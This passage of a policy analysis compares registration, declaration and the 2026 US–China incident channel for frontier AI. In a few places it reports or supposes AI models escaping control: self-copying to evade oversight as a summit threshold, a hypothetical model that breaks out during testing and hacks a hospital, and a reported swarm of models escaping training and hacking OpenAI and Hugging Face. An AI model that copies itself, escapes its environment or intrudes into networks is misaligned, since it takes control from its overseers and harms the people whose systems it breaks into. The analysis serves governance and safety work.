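The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closest to setting shared thresholds. In a ministerial statement that China did not sign, 27 countries and the EU said they intended to identify the levels at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples included help with chemical or biological weapons and a model's ability to evade human oversight by copying itself. These overlap with the red lines that the scientists had signed in Beijing ten weeks earlier, which could have influenced the ministers, though officials had been discussing the same dangers since Bletchley. Like the early-warning thresholds in the Venice statement, the ministers' thresholds would have shown when a model needs stronger safeguards, not when a developer has to register it.

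The ministers wanted proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the Paris statement has no thresholds. About sixty countries signed it, including China, while the United States and Britain refused. A year later in New Delhi, more than eighty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration mainly about access to AI and its economic benefits. It relies on voluntary measures for security and does not mention a register of models. The number of signatories had tripled since Bletchley, but the texts had moved further from what the scientists wanted.

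Companies promised more than states did. In Seoul, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds. One signatory was Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing statement that March.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, had signed too. It would choose and publish its own thresholds. It would also share more detailed information with its home government "as appropriate", the closest any summit text comes to registration. But Larkfield would decide what was appropriate, and if it told officials nothing about its next training run, it would risk only criticism. Its government would have no obligation to other governments, because it had made no promise. In New Delhi, some companies also pledged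 to publish aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Neither pledge would give officials information about an unreleased model.

Two other arrangements involve states more directly. AI safety institutes from nine countries and the EU formed a network that first met in November 2024, without China. The network resembles the first stage of the Venice plan, in which domestic authorities work together, but governments had agreed to it in Seoul, before the Venice meeting. Its members compare testing methods and cannot impose requirements on developers or each other. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a binding treaty that opened for signature on the day the Venice dialogue began. States that ratify it must have measures to assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They can do this without a register of frontier models.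 The treaty does not cover national security.

### The United Nations and China's proposed organisation

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the two bodies foreseen in the Global Digital Compact. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. Their reports may inform policy but not prescribe it, and military AI is outside their mandate. The panel cannot require companies or states to provide information, so it depends on what developers publish or volunteer. National registers could give it better evidence if governments chose to share some of what they hold. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the United States was one of two countries that voted against.

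The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to every UN member. The General Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Each meeting mainly produces a summary by its co-chairs. A state that attends can propose registration to all the others, which it could not do at a summit with a selected guest list. However, the meeting cannot adopt binding rules, and the Assembly did not ask either body to ensure that states adopt registration.

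China has proposed a separate institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the idea in Shanghai in July 2025, the day after the IDAIS meeting there ended, and suggested the city as the headquarters. China emphasised shared development, help for poorer countries, and coordination of rules and technical standards. An organisation with a founding treaty could oblige its members to keep registers and declare training runs, but only if the treaty included those duties, and they would bind only the states that joined. If the United States did not join, the organisation could not require declarations from the country where several of the leading developers train their models.

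American membership looks unlikely. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### The US–China talks of 2026

The United States and China held one round of AI talks under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The subject came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but accounts differ on what the leaders settled. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), they agreed to launch a dialogue between governments. Lim and Kok (2026),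 in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that they discussed the idea but did not formalise it. Both accounts can be true if the leaders agreed to talk and left the arrangements for later.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. In June he had said the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). The September talks were the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office, according to *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026).

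On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the dialogue now existed, and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent didn't explain how it would work, but said Washington wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (quoted in Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The next day Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

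It accepted within the week. Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published statements on the 26th. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), which gives the Chinese version, describes a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement gave little detail and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while China called them an AI dialogue.

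On 10 November Bessent described a wider agenda. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the only part of the talks that concerns models before anything goes wrong, but it covers testing methods, which a government can explain without naming a model. China's public summary did not mention this item, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

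Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major operations. This goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but BigGo is a news aggregator, and its report doesn't explain what the guardrails are. None of these accounts mentions registration or declarations of training runs.

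### A notice after the event

The incident channel differs from the scientists' proposal mainly in its timing. Suppose Larkfield, an American company, starts a training run on 10 March and finishes in mid-May. On 14 August, during a security test, the model gets onto the internet and breaks into a Chinese hospital's network.

If the United States had a register like the one in the Beijing clause, American officials would have known about the run in March or soon after. If it also declared significant runs, as the Venice signatories hoped, Chinese officials might have known by the summer. Under the incident channel, Chinese officials hear nothing until after the break-in, five months after training began, and then only if Larkfield notices the break-in and tells its government, and officials there decide it is serious enough to pass on.

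| | Registration (Beijing clause) | Declaration (Venice statement) | Incident notice (US–China channel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who informs whom | Developer informs its own government | State informs other states | State informs the other state |
| What sets it off | A model or training run above a threshold | A "significant" training run | A serious incident; no public definition |
| When | Before or during training, or once the model exists | Not stated | After the incident |
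| Which models it covers | All above the threshold, including harmless ones | Models from declared runs | Only those involved in an incident |
| Status in December 2026 | No equivalent in either country for all large training runs | No agreement | Agreed in principle; workings unpublished |

The example resembles real events. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of its training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. Lim and Kok put the number of agents at 700. Registration alone would not have stopped them, because it does not secure the training environment, but officials could have learned from it beforehand that OpenAI was training such a system and whom to call. Beijing could have learned through the incident channel that the attack was an accident,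 which would matter a great deal if another swarm broke into a Chinese ministry.

Preventing that kind of misunderstanding differs from the scientists' purpose, and the channel can do it without either government learning anything about models that have behaved well.

The published arrangements give little detail, even for this purpose. Nobody has announced who will staff the channel or what a government should do when it receives an alert. Descriptions of what counts as an incident also differ. In September Bessent spoke of threats to national security, the Chinese statement refers to "AI-related incidents", and in November Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models. Voice-cloning fraud would fit the Chinese wording but probably neither of Bessent's descriptions. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without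 shared criteria a technical event could still look like an attack.

The channel also depends on domestic reporting. The United States has no general federal requirement to report incidents, only state laws such as California's. A register could also help a government that receives a notice find out whether companies in its own country have models that could do the same thing.

### Obstacles

Analysts cite mistrust more often than any other obstacle. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant, Edelman, said that dialogue on these issues takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Mutual interest is enough to support a warning about an accident, since both countries lose if the accident leads to a confrontation. But it may not be enough to support declarations, which would give a rival information even when there was no danger.

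Earlier hotlines also have a poor record. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, officials in Washington could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told them that the new mechanism would be easy to achieve but the two governments might not use it effectively. Harjani also noted that it does not include companies, although they would usually be the first to know of an incident.

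The American and Chinese governments each blame the other's conduct in the AI race. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models through distillation, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. While the dispute lasts, American officials have a reason not to tell Beijing which unreleased models are the most capable, because that would show which ones are worth copying.

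Chinese officials have a similar reason not to disclose training compute. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the United States tightened its restrictions on chip sales to China. The new measures also cover data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne. If Beijing declared a large training run at such a site, Washington would learn where the controls had failed and could fix them. The negotiators kept chip controls out of the September talks, which made it easier to agree on an incident channel. Excluding chip controls from talks on declarations would be much harder, because a declaration of training compute is also evidence about chips.

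ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes how the quarrel between the two countries affects even people who favour cooperation. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and wrote that this would require cooperation with China, but he also wanted the United States to keep its chip restrictions and slow China's progress. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Trump objects to regulation for a different reason, that it would help China overtake the United States, and has not made an exception for registers.

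The two bureaucracies are also unevenly prepared. The United States sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a "mismatch". The Cyberspace Administration, which keeps China's list of AI services, was only a supporting agency in the earlier talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Geopolitechs adds that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

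In 2026 finance and trade officials took the lead in the AI talks between China and the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the September meeting as part of the two countries' trade consultations. Linking the talks to trade gives them regular meetings and senior attention. It also means that a breakdown over tariffs could end the AI talks too, and that the participants are not the people who test models.

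### Could the channel grow?

Several analysts favor starting with a narrow system. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it could become the first US–China mechanism for AI crises, and that the two countries would not need to trust each other first. Sun wanted named contacts, a shared classification of incidents and emergency procedures. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, an article by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) on the planned incident line, makes the case for starting small in its title.

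Classifying incidents is the most likely way for governments to move from reporting incidents to reporting models. Officials have to agree on what makes an incident serious enough for a call, for example that a model copied itself to outside computers or broke into a network without instructions. These are capabilities, and several are on the scientists' list of red lines. A useful notice would also have to identify the model and say whether copies are still running and whether anyone can download the weights. After a few such notices, the two governments would have a common format for describing a dangerous model. They could then use it to give notice of a model that had shown such a capability in a test, before it caused any harm.

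Nuclear diplomacy offers a precedent for this kind of growth. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and to give advance notice of missile tests that would cross their own borders toward the other country. In 1988, 25 years after the hotline, they extended advance notice to every launch of a long-range ballistic missile, making it routine to declare launches that were usually harmless. Each side had to give notice at least 24 hours ahead and state the date, launch area and impact area.

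The comparison is imperfect because training runs are harder to verify than launches. Each side could detect the other's launches by satellite, so a state gained little by hiding one and would probably be caught. A training run gives off no such signal, and the methods for checking one are mostly unfinished. Incident notices are easier to trust because the victim often has its own evidence. The channel could therefore grow considerably as a system for warnings and shared test methods, but exclude training runs until inspectors can check them.

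Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne mentions two pieces of unfinished business for that meeting, the cut in import duties and the future of the tariff truce.
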